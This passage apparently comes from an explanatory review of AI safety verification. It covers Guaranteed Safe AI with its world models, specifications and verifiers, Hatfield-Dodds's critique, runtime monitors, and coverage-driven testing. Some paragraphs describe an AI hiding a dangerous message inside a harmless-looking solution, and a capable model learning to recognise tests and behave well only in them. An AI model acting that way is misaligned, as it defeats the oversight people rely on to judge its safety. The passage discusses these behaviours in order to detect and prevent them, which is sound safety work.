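The largest experiment in the paper used GPT-2, a small, old language model, and allowed changes to 147,456 parameters. All 50 tested versions inside the region were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it, which the verifier would have rejected. "Safe" meant only that the model hadn't become much worse at predicting text. *L* was estimated with a safety factor of five, so the zero misses depend on that estimate being high enough.

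Scrivens lists other cases in which the limits don't apply or hardly matter. If developers allow only changes from a set they verified in advance, overlapping evidence is no longer a problem for the gate. For a short series, perhaps up to 100 changes with a generous risk budget, an ordinary classifier may be good enough.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals for checking what an AI system does instead of certifying the system itself. Every output has to pass through a structure with three parts, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes as follows:

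- A world model predicts what could happen as a result of an output.
- A safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable.
- A verifier proves that, according to the world model, the output stays within the specification, or that the probability of breaking it is below some limit.

The case for this approach is that tests can't cover every situation in which a powerful AI system might act, while a proof can cover every situation that the world model allows. Society already demands strong evidence that aircraft and nuclear plants are safe. Other companies and governments could also check the proof themselves instead of trusting the developer.

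Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, accepts that formal proofs are useful but thinks their supporters promise too much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that a model with even a few billion parameters is far too large for existing proof tools. He also objects more generally that the three-part structure only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend that effort thinking directly about what could go wrong.

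The same doubt applies to the specification. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on checking the work of AI programmers, describes every verifier as a proxy for what people want. People never fully state what they want, and training a model against the proxy widens the gap between it and their intentions.

Supporters can answer the objection about size because the verifier examines an output, such as a plan for running a power grid, and not the billions of parameters that produced it. They say the world model has to be cautious but not exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. This applies Astrée's over-approximation to the physical world, where a false alarm is a safe action that the verifier blocks.

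They also propose a safeguard in case the world model is wrong. A monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler, more cautious system if they diverge. In one version, the verifier needs to prove only that the cautious system could still bring everything back to safety over the next few steps, which is much easier than proving that the AI's whole plan is safe.

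An AI could also hide a dangerous message in a harmless-looking solution. To prevent this, supporters suggest proving that the solution is both correct and the only one possible. The AI can then only hand it over or decline, so it can't hide a message in the wording. Most practical tasks have many solutions, and for those the post suggests limiting how much information the choice among them can carry.

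The disagreement is clearest in biology. Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving that a piece of DNA is harmless to humans is far beyond current science, since researchers don't yet know what much of our own genetic material does. The post replies that a proof needn't simulate a whole body, because showing that none of a virus's proteins can get the virus through the membrane of a human cell would be enough to guarantee that it can't infect people. This test would block some useful gene therapies as false alarms, but it would let no infectious virus through.

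That guarantee would hold only if the list of membrane proteins were complete and the predictions about how proteins interact were reliable. The post acknowledges that the wider scheme is too hard for current technology. The guarantee would also cover only the harm in the specification, so a virus that destroys crops could pass. A world model that leaves out a mechanism makes no allowance for it. A monitor helps only if it measures the right thing and reacts before the damage is done.

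So Hatfield-Dodds is right that the doubt moves to the world model, but it may be easier to examine there. Engineers can read an explicit world model, test its parts and argue about its assumptions, which is harder to do with the assumptions behind a test result. How much this helps depends on how well people understand the domain. The post recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and critical software, but says it is unsuitable for chatbots because nobody can formally specify what makes a conversation safe. It also doesn't claim to make an AI's own goals safe.

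### Looking for situations that nobody thought of

Proofs can't reveal that a specification has left something out. Chip designers have long dealt with this problem through coverage-driven verification. Developers of self-driving cars now use the method too, and an engineer who helped create it has proposed applying it to AI alignment.

Testers first list the ways situations can differ. For a medical AI, these might include the patient's age, the disease, missing test results and a doctor who disagrees. A program then generates random situations from across this range, checks the system's behaviour in each and records which parts of the range it has covered. Testers direct further tests at the gaps, and when a test reveals a problem that the specification didn't cover, they extend the specification.

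In one such case, a delivery robot stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a road crossing. Its specification didn't mention that a robot could be dangerous while doing nothing, because nobody had thought of that. In the engineer's experience, omissions like this cause more serious failures than ordinary programming errors.

Coverage figures need to be interpreted as carefully as error rates. If situations differ in ten ways, with ten possibilities for each, there are 10 billion combinations but only 4,500 pairs of possibilities. A set of tests can cover every pair and still miss a flaw that appears only when three particular possibilities occur together. Coverage figures also don't account for any kind of difference that the testers left out of their list.

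Eventually the tests find fewer new flaws. With ordinary products, this can mean that few flaws are left or that the tests are missing the rest. With a capable AI system, it can also mean that the system has learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. The engineer is confident that the method can find flaws that resemble ordinary bugs, but much less confident that it can find deliberate deception.

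Removing ordinary flaws still makes deception easier to investigate, because fewer innocent explanations remain for odd behaviour. Testers can also go back to versions saved earlier in training and try them in new situations. A model is unlikely to learn to deceive its testers all at once, and a half-formed habit should be easier to spot. If the saved versions behave better in obvious tests than in realistic situations, and the difference grows from one version to the next, the model has probably been learning to recognise tests. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that it hasn't, since the later versions may recognise the new situations as tests too.
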